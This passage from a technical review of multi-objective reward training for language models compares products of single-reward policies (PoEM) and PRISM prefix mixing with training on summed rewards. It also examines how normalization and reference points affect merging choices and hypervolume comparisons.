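In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested how well the multiplication rule holds for real policies. They trained small Qwen3 models on single rewards and others on weighted sums of the same rewards, then compared the product of the single-reward policies with the policies trained on the sums. When the rewards came from reward models, the product achieved 78% to 108% of the improvement from training on the sum. For math problems with rewards for correctness and length, the product's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of that of the policy trained on the sum, and its average response length was within 15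 tokens.

The plain product underestimated the change from training when the specialists were trained on simple rule-based rewards, such as vocabulary diversity, with GRPO or direct preference optimization. Hamidieh and colleagues explain that their versions of these methods discard a reward's scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and direct preference optimization learns only which of two responses has the higher reward. Every policy, including the one trained on the sum, therefore moves about equally far from the reference policy. Averaging several unrelated changes partly cancels them, so the product moves less far than the policy trained on the sum.

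The proposed remedy is to enlarge the product's change until it is about as big as a typical specialist's. If N specialists make uncorrelated changes of equal size, the average change is 1/√N as large, so the correction multiplies it by √N, which is 4 for 16 rewards. With the correction, the product achieved 83% to 100% of the trained policies' improvement. The targets in these tests were weighted sums of z-scores, so normalization had already set the balance between rewards.

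Hamidieh and colleagues can also estimate the weights when they know only the desired overall reward. They use that reward to score a small set of responses, then use regression to find the combination of specialists that best predicts the scores. Like weights learned from people's choices, the fitted weights compensate for each specialist's scale.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that differences in scale and calibration make reward weights an unreliable way to control trade-offs. They propose PRISM, which trains one language model with a separate learned prefix for each reward. Another prefix defines a negative policy, which learns to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. At each token, PRISM combines the scores zₖ that the model gives to possible next tokens under each prefix:

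combined score = α₁z₁ + … + αₙzₙ − γz₋, with α₁ + … + αₙ − γ = 1,

where z₋ comes from the negative policy. Users can change the α without retraining.

However, the paper's derivation doesn't support the argument about scale. It starts from a weighted sum of raw rewards and arrives at a product of policies, so doubling a reward would change the result just as it does in ordinary training. In practice, PRISM is insensitive to units because it z-scores each reward within the group of responses, as GDPO does, before training that reward's policy.

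The table shows results on two sets of science questions, averaging the percentages of answers that had the right format, were correct, and were both.

| Model | GRPO on summed rewards | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 63.2 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

Liang and colleagues report 71.3 for PRISM in the second row, but averaging their published percentages as in the other rows gives 65.9. That reduces PRISM's lead over GDPO from 8.0 points to 2.6. The large gain in the first row came mostly from formatting. On the harder questions, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 26% of GDPO's, but 33% were correct, compared with 28% of GDPO's. The negative policy may also have contributed, so the gains can't all be credited to keeping the rewards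 separate.

### Choosing coefficients and measuring fronts

Merging lets a developer postpone choosing a trade-off until after training. If they then choose the merging coefficients by a weighted sum of validation scores, those scores need a common unit. Rame and colleagues found that in image captioning, setting the coefficients equal to the user's weights was close to optimal. But they normalized each metric so that the starting model scored 1 and the worst model scored 0, and the same weights would have meant something different in other units. A developer can avoid the problem by asking users which merged model they prefer overall.

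Kong and colleagues normalize each reward to run from 0 to 1 before choosing a merged model for a user. Their two criteria are the weighted sum of the rewards and the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on any objective. Both compare points on different rewards.

Researchers often compare whole fronts by hypervolume. With two rewards, this is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than every model. (*Rewarded soups* measured from an ideal point instead, so lower was better.) By hypervolume, the search for merging coefficients in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) did better than random search in 11 of 12 settings.

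Doubling one reward's scores doubles every such area, as long as the reference point is scaled with them. The comparison between 0.367 and 0.340 on news articles therefore doesn't depend on the reward models' units. But comparing 0.367 on news articles with 1.176 on Reddit posts would be meaningless, because the scores can have different ranges on the two tasks.

The ranking of methods can change if the reference point stays fixed while the normalization changes. Kong and colleagues place theirs at −0.1 on every normalized reward. Suppose a comparison of two methods also includes a specialist trained only on the first of two rewards. After min-max scaling over all three models, the specialist scores 1 and 0 on the two rewards, method A's only model scores 0 and 1, and method B's only model scores 0.3 and 0.2. The areas for the two methods are

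- A: (0 + 0.1) · (1 + 0.1) = 0.11
- B: (0.3 + 0.1) · (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.12

so B wins. Now add a third method whose model would score −1 on the first reward and 0.5 on the second. Rescaling to include it raises A's first score to 0.5 and B's to 0.65. The areas become 0.66 and 0.23, and A wins by a wide margin, although neither A's model nor B's has changed.
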